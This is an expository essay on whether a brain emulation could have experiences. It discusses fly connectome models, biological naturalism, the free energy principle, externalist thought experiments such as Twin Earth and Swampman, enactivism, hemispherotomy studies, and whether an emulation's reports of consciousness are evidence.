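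In a larger test, the team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in both the model and real flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but always predicting "no" would have been right for 87 per cent. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Excluding these 106, the figure was 84 per cent, which is a better measure of what the wiring contributed.

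The model's errors also suggest what it leaves out. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the feeding tube. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps to drive feeding, so activating Phantom may free the third neuron from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something drives it, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that Usnea needs for processing neuropeptides (small signalling proteins that can act at a distance from any synapse), the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

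The model leaves out neuropeptides, direct electrical links between neurons, the shapes of neurons and the fly's internal state. A hungry fly and a full one may have the same wiring and taste the same sugar yet respond differently, so a rule based only on wiring and spikes can't be right for both. Premise 1 is therefore false of the fly model as a copy of the whole brain, though the model approximates the circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae well. These failures give no reason to think that a more detailed program couldn't include the missing factors.

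### The fly with a virtual body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. The launch announcement, which Human Progress reposted, attributed the behaviour to the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics and said the earlier brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the model's score in the test of 106 cell types, but its overall score was 91 per cent.

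In the blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Preserving Hope asked how the brain model in Eon Systems' virtual fly could move a body when it seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the detailed leg movements came from software controllers that had learned to imitate the walking of real flies. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, joined to another group's model of fly vision, and the body's shape came from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

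A few of the model's output neurons sent signals that made these controllers turn the body, move it forward or groom it. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the rest of the nervous system. The engineers set by hand how strongly each output affected movement. They called the activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative", because it hardly influenced the simulated fly's behavior.

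Eon Systems compares the chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. The comparison is fair, and it implies that the smooth walking is evidence about the controllers rather than the brain model. The company also says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

A body with well-trained controllers could hide serious errors in the brain that steers it. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports a warning from Brunton, whose team built a model to illustrate the problem. She says deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, can reproduce a fly's behaviour very well even when the model is biologically unrealistic. According to the article, Eon used this method to join its components, but Eon itself describes imitation learning and hand-set connections. Either way, lifelike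 movement is weak evidence that a model's internal causes are right.

### Two complaints about missing biology

Even if engineers filled all these gaps, people who think living tissue is essential to experience could still reject premise 1 by saying that non-living parts cannot reproduce the relevant dynamics. Or they could reject premise 2 by saying that non-living parts might reproduce the dynamics without producing experience.

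If a chemical affects the timing of a neuron's firing, a copy that ignores the chemical will have the wrong dynamics, which is evidence against premise 1 for that copy. The chemical is evidence against premise 2 only if it matters to experience in some way beyond its effects on the dynamics.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, have experience. He takes the name from Searle but uses it in a slightly different sense. He argues that what a brain does may be impossible to separate from what it is. This could be a reason to reject either premise, and his examples don't all count against the same one.

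### What a neuron's job includes

Many of the examples concern how much a neuron does besides firing. Seth draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argued in 2022 that mental functions are closely intertwined with the chemistry that supports them. Evolution builds on whatever is already there rather than designing parts to be replaceable, and over time the parts come to depend on one another in ways that may look arbitrary but are hard to undo.

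One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain. It passes through cell membranes, so it affects cells that have no synapse with the cell that released it. A silicon neuron would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at what Seth calls an infeasible number of locations.

This is a serious obstacle for a chip in a living brain, but it may be less serious for software. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 trillion cubes 10 micrometres across. Storing one gas concentration for each cube would take far fewer numbers than storing the strengths of 100 trillion connections. If the cubes had to be 1 micrometre across, there would be 1,000 times as many, about 12 for every connection. Storing and updating that many numbers would be a practical obstacle, but it would not show that a non-living machine cannot have the right dynamics.

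A 2023 study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggests that neurons produce some of their spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Suppose two neurons have the same voltage and receive the same input, but one fires because it is closer to a harmful build-up. A model that tracks only voltage will get one of them wrong, but a programmer can correct this by adding a variable for the build-up. The model neuron will then fire when it should, even though the machine has no tissue for the build-up to damage.

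Seth describes a general way to look for such problems. A coarse description is causally closed if its current state is enough to predict its next state, allowing for chance, as in the condition g(f(x)) = F(g(x)). Engineers design computers so that this holds, which is why a programmer can ignore the voltages. There was no evolutionary pressure for it to hold in neurons, and Seth suggests that researchers might measure how far it does. If it fails at the level of spikes, an emulation has to reproduce finer detail, but the failure doesn't show that doing so requires living material.

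Non-living things can also depend on fine physical detail. Seth recalls that in the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure silicon chips for various tasks. Some of the chips worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Nobody would call these chips alive, but their functions were as entangled with their material as Cao says neurons' functions are. A copy of such a chip might have worked, but only if it included the effects of layout and heat.

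Cao's examples therefore support a limited version of the first claim. Simple chips would probably be poor substitutes for neurons, so the surgery in the neuron-replacement story may be impossible, and an emulation based on spikes and wiring may well be inaccurate. The examples don't support the second claim, because they are all about how tissue behaves.

### Rhythms, fields and energy

According to Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that replacing living parts of the brain with non-living ones would inevitably change how the brain works inside and how the person behaves. In his book *Metazoa* (2020), Godfrey-Smith emphasizes large-scale electrical rhythms, in which activity across whole regions of the brain rises and falls together. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these rhythms as brain waves.

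These rhythms could matter because they influence when neurons fire. If that is why they matter, a program could calculate the electric field at each neuron and adjust the firing accordingly. But experience might instead consist partly in the rhythm itself, as a physical event. Software that calculated every field perfectly would then still lack something, because it would store the field strengths as numbers without producing a field of the right shape. This would be an objection to premise 2 at the level of neurons' states.

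If experience depended on the brain's electrical rhythms, that would not show that it requires living cells, because engineers could build hardware whose own voltages rose and fell together. The evidence also leaves open whether experience depends on these rhythms or on the firing of neurons, since both change when people fall asleep or undergo anaesthesia.

In 2025 Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who helped devise the brain-replay thought experiment, proposed a view they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but think biological computation mixes discrete events such as spikes with continuous changes, does not divide neatly into levels, and is shaped partly by the brain's limited energy supply. On this view, standard digital computers perform the wrong kind of computation, though other artificial systems might perform the right kind.

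The continuous part of the brain's activity is hard to copy exactly. Seth points out that digital computers can only approximate many continuous processes, and that small errors grow in a chaotic system. But brains are noisy, and a stray molecule can also change which neuron fires next. Even the woman's own brain, restarted from almost the same state, would not repeat its activity spike for spike, so it would be unreasonable to expect that of a copy. A copy could still give each possible next state about the right probability.

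The argument from energy starts with what Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called mortal computation. An ordinary computer corrects small errors to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. This takes energy, but it allows another machine to run the same program with the same result. Brains use energy so efficiently that Seth thinks they cannot be computing this way. If they compute at all, each computation depends on the particular tissue that performs it and is lost when that tissue dies.

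This is a good reason to doubt that a brain contains a program that someone could move to another machine. It is a weaker objection to emulation, because a digital computer can spend extra energy calculating what the tissue would have done. Seth replies that the computer would then be performing a different computation from the brain's, even if it arrived at the same results. The dispute about premise 2 is whether that difference matters to experience, and the brain's energy use does not settle it.

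### Meat machines

Block, who devised the nation of China example, raised the second claim in a 2025 paper on whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. He distinguishes the computational role of a process from the biological mechanism that fills the role. He thinks people have neglected the possibility that experience requires the biological mechanism.

Block points out that whether roles or mechanisms matter most for experience affects how we judge animals as well as machines. If roles matter most, a sophisticated AI system may be a better candidate for experience than a simple animal, but if mechanisms do, the animal is the better candidate because its nerve cells work much as ours do. Someone who is confident that both have experience, or that neither does, needs a further reason.

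The most obvious evidence for biological naturalism is that every being we know to have experience is alive. Seth thinks this makes the view no more speculative than computational functionalism. That seems right, but these beings also have nervous systems organised in a certain way. We would observe the same thing whether experience required life, that organisation or both.

Deep anaesthesia comes closest to separating life from the brain's organisation. Neurons stay alive while experience disappears, so life is not enough for experience, as Seth accepts. But we have no case in which the organisation stays the same while something else replaces the living tissue. The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Even if he is right, anaesthesia would not be such a case, because neurons with disrupted mitochondria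 also signal differently.

### Feeling and staying alive

Seth also has a positive argument for connecting experience with life. It begins with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects its guesses when they are wrong. On this theory, what we see is the brain's current best guess about what is in front of us.

The brain makes similar guesses about the body, mainly to control it. When someone stands up, their blood pressure has to rise for a moment or they may faint. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. He points out that regulation also happens within each cell, which keeps rebuilding its own parts and membrane, unlike a car factory, which does not rebuild itself. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. If perception grew out of bodily regulation,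 and regulation out of the self-production of cells, experience may depend on life at every level.

The link between the top and the bottom of this chain is the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The principle concerns a quantity called variational free energy:

free energy = surprise + error of belief

Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability that the system's model assigns to the signal it received. The error of belief measures how far the system's present belief about the signal's cause is from the belief it should have, given the signal. This error is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

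Suppose an animal's model gives a 10 per cent chance that its body is too cold. A temperature sensor reads "low" 80 per cent of the time when the body is too cold and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The overall probability of a low reading is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, and its surprise is −ln 0.17, or 1.77. After a low reading, the animal ought to raise its estimate of being too cold to 0.08/0.17, or 47 per cent. If it sticks to 10 per cent, the error in its belief adds 0.32 to the surprise, giving a free energy of 2.09. Correcting the belief lowers the free energy to 1.77. If the animal moves somewhere warmer and gets a normal reading, which has a probability of 0.83 under its model, the free energy falls to 0.19. Perception and action both reduce free energy, and by keeping it low the animal tends to stay in the states it needs to survive.

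This calculation doesn't require an animal, and a short program could do it for a greenhouse. Seth therefore needs the stronger claim that, in living things, this statistical quantity is in some physical sense the same as the energy that drives metabolism. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means. He supports it partly with Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. But that minimum applies to silicon as well as to cells, so it cannot set living things apart.

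The argument is more convincing as an explanation of why human experience feels the way it does. Hunger, fear and relief make sense in a creature that has to keep itself alive, and a theory that ignored this would miss something important. Seth says this modest version of his view is easier to defend than the claim that experience cannot occur without life, and he acknowledges that his case as a whole is not watertight. The modest version is compatible with both premises, because an emulation could reproduce the regulation that gives human feelings their character.

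### Adding every detail

A functionalist can answer all these objections by saying that engineers can add neuropeptides, glia, electric fields or oxygen compounds to the emulation if they affect the brain's dynamics, and leave them out if they don't. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave it to experiments to determine which variables are essential.

A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, the study behind Brunton's warning, points out that biological data will always be incomplete and noisy. The reviewer doubts that cataloguing more parameters will by itself produce working simulations, and cites the failure of the Blue Brain project, which tried to simulate brain tissue in great detail. This is a reason to be pessimistic about when premise 1 will come true of a human brain, but not a reason to think it never could.

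Functionalists have more trouble with the reply that one of the details a copy might leave out is life itself. Suppose the programmer adds cells' self-maintenance to the emulation by giving each simulated cell a number for the condition of its membrane. The number falls with wear and rises with repair, and the simulated cell dies if it reaches zero. The memory chip that stores the number is undamaged when this happens. But if someone pours coffee into the computer, the emulation stops, however healthy its simulated cells are. The program has copied the rules of self-maintenance, but the computer running it still depends on a power supply and a repair service.

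In Chandaria and colleagues' scheme, such a machine could match the brain at the computational level but not at the organismic level. To match it at both, the hardware would have to rebuild its own parts and break down if it failed. Seth would count a machine like that as living in the relevant sense, even if it contained no carbon. He also says that implementing the mechanisms of consciousness at the right level of detail would, by definition, produce consciousness. He doesn't mind if the special properties of life turn out to be functional organisation on a very fine scale.

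Read this way, Seth's position is compatible with premise 2 if the copy matches the brain's organisation in enough detail. He and the functionalist disagree about how much detail is enough. Block's possibility is more radical if it means that no match in organisation would be enough without the right biological material. None of the evidence about neurons supports that stronger claim, because all of it concerns differences in what the material does.

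A functionalist can still question whether a machine would have to maintain itself to have experiences. Dialysis machines take over part of patients' bodily regulation, and the patients go on having experiences. A biological naturalist will answer that the patients' neurons still maintain themselves. When blood stops reaching the brain, people lose consciousness within about ten seconds, long before most of the cells die, so experience needs a constant supply of energy. But the neurons' normal signalling fails at about the same time. An emulation that kept up the signalling would therefore have replaced what the patient lost, unless metabolism also contributes to experience in some other way.

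Nobody has found or ruled out such a contribution. If there is one, the argument could still apply to a machine that maintained itself as a living body does, but it would not apply to a program on an ordinary computer, however many biological details the programmer included.

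## Body, surroundings and history

A machine that reproduced everything inside the woman's skull would still have a different body, surroundings and past. A system's causal dynamics don't specify what sends its inputs or how it reached its present state. Two systems could therefore have the same dynamics, state and inputs but different contexts. If experience can vary with context, premise 2 is false at any grain that leaves context out.

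When the woman looks at a glass of water, her mental state is about the glass, and it also feels a certain way to her. Philosophers use "content" to mean what a state is about. Many accept that content depends partly on context, but far fewer think that how the state feels also depends on context.

### Water, arthritis and a swamp

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Fodor (2009), in *It ain't in the head*, retells the story with two glasses that look alike, only one of which contains water. Suppose that in 1750, before anyone could tell the liquids apart, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both say "Water is good to drink". The woman on Earth is talking about H₂O and her double about XYZ, although nothing relevant inside their heads differs.

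In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, the liquid called "water" on Twin Earth is chemically different from water on Earth. A person and their double on the other planet couldn't be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water, but two copies of a brain emulation in silicon could be. If engineers ran one copy on each planet for long enough, the copies would use the word "water" for different liquids even though their circuits matched in every detail.

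Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that content also depends on other people. In his example, a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him he is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and inner history, in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. He says the same words there and is right. Burge concluded that the man has a different belief in the second community, because its experts use the word differently.

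Both women on Putnam's planets reach for the glass when they are thirsty, so they have something in common that explains what they do. Some philosophers call it narrow content, and here it is roughly the thought that the clear liquid from the tap is good to drink. A machine that reproduced a woman's brain dynamics would share at least this much with her, and it would reason and plan as she does.

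In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to carry on writing philosophy. According to Davidson, the Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean by "house" what he meant, because it never learned the word. He doubted that it had any thoughts.

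Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of skin may be equally red and peeling, but if the sun burned one and a lamp burned the other, only the first is sunburnt. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, even though the word mentions its cause. Davidson argued that thoughts can likewise be in the head, even though what makes them the thoughts they are is partly outside it. The comparison also shows that little may follow from a difference in content, since both patches hurt equally and need the same treatment.

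### What a copy inherits

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske thought that a mental state's content depends on its history, specifically on what evolution selected it, or learning trained it, to do. They thought mental states have functions similar to those of organs. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and have offspring. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function.

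Dretske's example was a bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If someone moves a southern bacterium north, its magnets guide it up to the surface and it dies. It seems natural to say that the magnets have misled the bacterium about where the safe water is. Its present workings alone can't explain this mistake, because they are working normally. It is a mistake only in relation to the job that the magnets did for the bacterium's ancestors. Even so, theorists dispute whether the magnets represent magnetic north, which they respond to, or water without oxygen, which the bacterium needs.

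Learning can give parts of the brain functions within a single lifetime. Suppose a group of cells in the woman's brain responded to her sister's face, and learning strengthened their connections because of that response. On Dretske's view, this gave the cells the function of indicating that her sister is present.

Swampman's cells have the same connections, but he has no relatives, ancestors or past learning to explain why they are there. Millikan's theory therefore implies that he has no beliefs, which many philosophers find absurd and count against the theory. Millikan replied that she was describing what beliefs are in real animals, as chemists describe what water is, and that intuitions about an imaginary creature can't refute such a theory.

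An emulation is in a much better position than the Swampman, which resembles Davidson only by luck. Technicians copied the strength of the emulation's connection for the sister's face from the woman's brain, where the face had shaped that connection. If the sister had looked different, the machine would be different too.

It is less clear whether the machine inherits the connection's function along with its strength. In biology, copying passes on functions, since a newly copied gene already has the function its predecessors had. But the scanner would copy a useless connection as faithfully as a useful one, and a strict theorist could say that nothing in the machine has a function until the machine has done some learning of its own. In that case, the machine would begin much like the Swampman and acquire beliefs over the following weeks, without any sudden change a visitor could notice.

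### From content to feeling

None of this undermines premise 2 as long as a mental state's content is separate from how it feels. H₂O and XYZ presumably taste the same. But some philosophers think that what an experience represents determines how it feels.

They have a good motive for this, as an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* shows. Suppose Bertie sees a green after-image. He is experiencing a green thing, but there is no green object in front of him or inside his head, so the thing he experiences appears not to be physical. A representational theorist answers that the green thing doesn't exist. Bertie's experience represents it, just as a novel can describe a detective who never lived. For Lycan, in *The Representational Theory of Qualia*, the felt qualities of experience are contents of this kind.

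If that is right, the arguments about content also apply to feeling:

1. How an experience feels depends on which qualities it represents.
2. Which qualities it represents depends on the subject's surroundings or history.
3. So how it feels depends on the subject's surroundings or history.

This conclusion is called phenomenal externalism. Dretske and Michael Tye defended versions of it, as did Lycan in *The case for phenomenal externalism* (2001). Dretske accepted the consequence that the Swampman has no experiences, although its body and brain are in exactly the same state as those of a man who has them. Tye avoided this consequence by allowing that a creature without ancestors can represent whatever its states track when it is functioning well.

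The opposing view is that experience depends only on what is inside the subject. Block has held that the experience would occur in any brain in the right state, even one that formed by chance from drifting particles.

### Inverted Earth

Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) describes a case meant to separate feeling from content. On Inverted Earth, everything has the complement of its colour on Earth, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The colour words are also swapped, so people there call the sky "blue". In Bartlett's retelling, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, mad scientists knock you out, insert lenses that invert the colours you see, and take you to Inverted Earth. The two inversions cancel, so when you wake and look up at the yellow sky, your brain goes into the state that a blue sky used to cause. Your neighbours agree that the sky is "blue", and you notice no difference.

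At first you wrongly believe that the sky is blue. After many years among these people, though, your word "blue" means yellow, for the reasons Putnam and Burge gave. If visual states represent whatever normally causes them where one lives, the state you are in when you look at the sky also comes to represent yellow. Block argued that this state still feels the same as before. If he is right, a state's content can change while its feeling stays the same, so the feeling can't consist in the content.

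An externalist can reply that the feeling does change, and Bartlett points out that anyone who ties colour experience to one's normal environment eventually has to say this. You don't notice the change because your memories change with it, so you now remember the sky of your childhood as yellow. This is hard to accept about someone whose brain has been responding in the same way throughout. It is less strange than the dancing qualia case, in which a switch instantly changed how an apple looked, but only because the change is slow.

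Dretske preferred to deny that the content changes, and Tye did the same for creatures that evolved. If evolution settled long ago what the states of human colour vision represent, moving to another planet can't alter it. You will go on seeing the yellow sky there as blue for the rest of your life, and its look will never change. This reply answers Block's example, but it makes experience depend entirely on the remote past, which is why Dretske had to deny that the Swampman has experiences.

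Facts about colour give some support to the view that experience depends on what happens inside the nervous system. Pure light with a wavelength of about 580 nanometres looks yellow, and so does a suitable mixture of red and green light that contains nothing at that wavelength. Violet looks rather like red, although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. The similarities we see between colours match the visual system's responses more closely than they match the physics of light. An externalist can answer that experience represents complicated properties of surfaces, and that the visual system evolved to group them in this way. That answer is consistent, but it still relies mostly on the nervous system to explain why things look as they do.

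Phenomenal externalism would make premise 2 false as it stands, because an accidental duplicate of the brain could have the right dynamics without having any experience. Externalism might still allow the woman's emulation to have the same experience she does. If copying passes on the functions that evolution and learning gave her brain, the machine's states represent what hers do and, on Dretske's view, should feel the same.

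### A vat that turns into a body

Phenomenal externalists think that experience depends mainly on the past and on the objects of perception, while supporters of the embodied view think that it depends on the body here and now. One version of the embodied view, enactivism, holds that experience is something a living creature does as it regulates itself and deals with its surroundings. In Chandaria and colleagues' scheme, this puts the critical level at or near the bottom row, which includes the surroundings.

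Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, argued for enactivism by working through a familiar thought experiment. Surgeons remove a person's brain and keep it alive in a vat of nutrients, while a supercomputer sends its nerves the signals they would normally receive. People usually assume that the brain's experience would go on as before. Cosmelli and Thompson asked what the vat would have to do for that to happen.

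A vat that keeps a brain alive must supply blood, or something like it, and a steady flow is not enough. A brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen-derived energy. When a patch of tissue becomes active, the vessels around it normally widen within seconds. The brain also raises its own sugar supply by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenalin from the adrenal glands, and the cortisol then affects the brain. The tissue's needs change with its activity, most of which starts from within. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate that dealing with outside events takes no more than about 1 per cent of the brain's energy. So the vat can't follow a fixed schedule, and it and the brain have to regulate each other.

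The signals raise a similar problem. Whenever the brain sends a command to move the eyes, the computer must change what it sends along every fibre of the optic nerve to match the new line of sight, without upsetting the chemistry. Cosmelli and Thompson think the only realistic solution is to give the brain sense organs and limbs that it can control. The vat would then be a system that sustains itself, senses and acts. They propose as a default assumption that any adequate vat would be a surrogate body.

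Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, restated the argument with an idea from the philosopher Susan Hurley. To show that experience doesn't require a body, one has to disconnect the brain from the body, keep the brain's activity the same and see whether experience remains. If the activity can't stay the same without a body, nobody can carry out that test, even in thought, and we have to explain the brain and body together.

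This establishes less about experience than it may seem to. Thompson and Cosmelli grant Hurley's point that two people with the same brain states might always have the same experience, even if no brain could reach those states without a body. Premise 2 requires only that much. To go further, they compare an isolated brain to a stomach outside the body, which they say would not be digesting even if it went through all the states of a normal stomach. But digestion by definition involves food, whereas the two sides disagree about whether experience includes anything outside the brain.

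Jesse Prinz objects that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience the way some neurons' activity does, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such findings concern what someone who is already awake experiences, such as a face rather than a house. They want to know why the person is conscious at all, and the brain regions that matter most for that, deep in and around the brainstem, also regulate the body. This is a fair reply to Prinz, but it leaves open whether those regions matter because they regulate the body or because of the signals they send to the rest of the brain.

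An emulation also weakens the practical half of the argument. It needs data on how a blood supply would affect each neuron rather than blood itself, and a program could provide that data by simulating a body too. Thompson and Cosmelli would accept a surrogate body not made of flesh if it were organised enough like ours. They ask for real sense organs and limbs rather than virtual ones, but largely because they think no computer could calculate the right signals, a reason that would no longer apply if one could.

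### Dreams, paralysis and isolated cortex

Dreams are the most familiar experiences that occur with little contact with the world. During REM sleep, which produces the most vivid dreams, the brain blocks most movement and the senses have little influence. Dreams also occur in other sleep stages. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which people woken from non-REM sleep described a dream 45 per cent of the time. Another 33 per cent of the time they sensed that they had dreamed but could recall no content, and 22 per cent of the time they reported no experience.

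People can remain conscious while paralysed. Those with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by damage to the brainstem, may be able to move only their eyes, but can use eye movements to spell out clearly what they think and feel. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare while they kept him breathing. Afterwards he described what had happened around him and said he had been conscious throughout.

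These cases refute the idea that every experience requires sensing and moving while it happens, but they don't refute Thompson and Cosmelli, who count dreaming as something a living body does. A dreamer's brain still regulates breathing and blood pressure, and it has spent years in a moving body. Testing their view would require a human brain, or a large part of one, without these connections.

Surgeons come close to producing a brain cut off from its body and surroundings when they treat severe epilepsy by hemispherotomy. They disconnect the diseased cortex, often an entire hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient recovers and talks, using the other hemisphere. The isolated part receives almost no signals, apart from smell in some cases, and can't report anything.

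Colombo and colleagues compared recordings from the scalps of ten awake children before and after the operation, which isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in three. They measured how quickly the power of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. Power varies roughly as

power ∝ fᵃ

where f is the frequency and a, the spectral exponent, is negative. If a is −1, activity at 10 cycles a second has a tenth of the power of activity at 1 cycle a second. If a is −3, it has a thousandth. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, as slow waves take over.

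After surgery, the EEG's spectral exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children, indicating a shift towards slower activity. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the values fell between those of the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, while values on the other side of the brain were typical of wakefulness. The slow waves were still there up to three years after the operation. The connected side had also lost its links with the isolated cortex but hadn't slowed significantly, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slowing to the loss of signals from deeper structures, such as the thalamus and brainstem.

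They regard this as provisional evidence that the isolated cortex has little or no experience. Brain rhythms are an imperfect guide to consciousness, since people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. The children who had surgery also had an abnormal cortex before the operation.

Brain-scanning studies have been more equivocal. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, examined two children and found that activity in the isolated hemisphere resembled that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation, looking for the default-mode network, a group of regions that become active together when people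 daydream or remember. Only eight isolated hemispheres had enough undamaged tissue to analyse. In these, activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people, but the usual opposition between the network's activity and that of other regions was weaker.

Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Its presence is even weaker evidence of consciousness if Colombo and colleagues are right that it can persist in coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep. The slow waves seem to be better evidence, and they suggest that the isolated tissue is closer to dreamless sleep than to dreaming.

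That result fits enactivism, since living tissue disconnected from the body seems to have lost its experience. It fits premise 2 equally well, because the isolated cortex's activity changed along with its context. An emulation of the cortex alone would probably drift into slow waves too, so engineers would have to include the deeper structures or supply their signals.

### One emulation in three settings

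Suppose technicians start three copies of the woman's emulation from the same stored state. They put the first in a robot looking at a glass of water in her sister's kitchen. They connect the second to a virtual kitchen that sends it exactly the signals the robot receives. They give the third no input. All three have the same dynamics, but the third copy's states diverge from the others' at once, while the first two go through the same states for as long as their signals match.

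The robot thinks "That glass is full", and it is right. The virtual copy has the same thought in the narrow sense, but no glass is there. Cosmelli and Thompson list the positions philosophers take on such a brain: its beliefs are false, they are about its artificial surroundings, or it has no real beliefs. The answer seems to depend on how long the copy has been there. On its first day in the virtual kitchen, it means by "glass" what the woman meant, so it is mistaken. After thirty years, it might mean the thing in the program that it has been dealing with, and then the same sentence would be true.

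Unlike "that glass", "my sister" refers to the same thing in all three copies, the real sister, provided that a copied memory keeps its link to a person. The virtual copy is therefore wrong when it sees a familiar figure by the sink and thinks "My sister is home". The copy without input has no glass to think about as "that glass", but it can still wonder how the sister is. It may falsely believe that it is lying in a dark, silent room.

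What the copies may feel depends on the view:

| What experience depends on | Robot | Virtual kitchen | No input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner states and dynamics only | What the woman would feel there | The same as the robot | Whatever her brain would undergo without input |
| History, and copying passes on functions | What the woman would feel there | The same as the robot | Possibly something like a dream |
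| History, and copying does not pass on functions | Nothing at first | Nothing at first | Nothing |
| A body that sustains itself and acts | Something, if the robot is such a body | Probably nothing | Nothing |

An ordinary robot can't keep itself running, so it would not meet the condition in the last row. If Tye's rule for creatures without ancestors applied to emulations, it would give a different result for the virtual copy. The copy's colour states might come to represent features of the program, and how the kitchen looks to the copy might then change over the years with no change inside the copy.

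On the view in the top row, the third copy's experience depends on how much of the brain the technicians copied. If they copied only the cortex, they should expect slow waves and perhaps no experience. If they also copied the brainstem and thalamus, the copy might stay awake in the dark. Even then, it would lack the signals from a heart and lungs that the dreamer and the paralysed anaesthetist both had, so neither case is a close guide to what being the copy would be like.

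### Which kind of word is "pain"?

A pool can have waves but not ocean waves, because "wave" names a process and "ocean wave" also specifies where the wave is and where it came from. The dispute about whether body, surroundings and history matter is partly about whether "belief" and "pain" are more like "wave" or "ocean wave".

Like "ocean wave", many words for mental states describe a process partly by its surroundings or history. Nobody can remember a wedding that never took place, or recognise a stranger, whatever is going on inside them. "Believes that water is good to drink" seems to be another example, since it applies to the woman on Earth and not to her double. Each of these expressions has a related one that names only the process, as "seems to remember" does for "remembers".

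The word "pain" seems more like "wave". People can feel pain in a hand that a surgeon has removed, so the word can apply without a present injury to the part that seems to hurt. Anyone who thinks it still requires a certain past has to say that the Swampman feels no pain, even when he is screaming with a broken leg and is in exactly the same state as a man in agony. Even on that view, the emulation could feel pain, because its pain circuits are copies of circuits that evolved to respond to injury.

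## What the machine's behaviour and reports would show

If the machine is a successful copy, it will answer as the woman would when asked whether it is conscious. It will say that of course it is, and perhaps that it has a slight headache.

The machine's statement that it is conscious would be hard to use as evidence. Chalmers expects the statement because he thinks the machine would have the same experience as the person whose brain it reproduces. Searle and the integrated information theorists expect it too, but they think a program could produce that person's behaviour without the experience.

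### A prediction that everyone makes

Evidence favours a hypothesis when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Chandaria and colleagues express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of finding a sign in a conscious system divided by the probability of finding it in one that isn't conscious. In an invented example, patients coming round from surgery squeeze a nurse's hand on request 95 per cent of the time if they are conscious and 1 per cent of the time if they aren't. The ratio is 95, so a nurse who thought the chances were even should become 99 per cent confident that a patient is conscious after a squeeze. A working emulation would almost certainly say "I am conscious" whether or not it was conscious. The ratio is then 1, so the statement should not change anyone's estimate of whether the emulation is conscious.

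A ratio is also specific to the population in which it was measured. The figures for hand-squeezing might work very well for patients but be useless for a robot with a motor in its palm.

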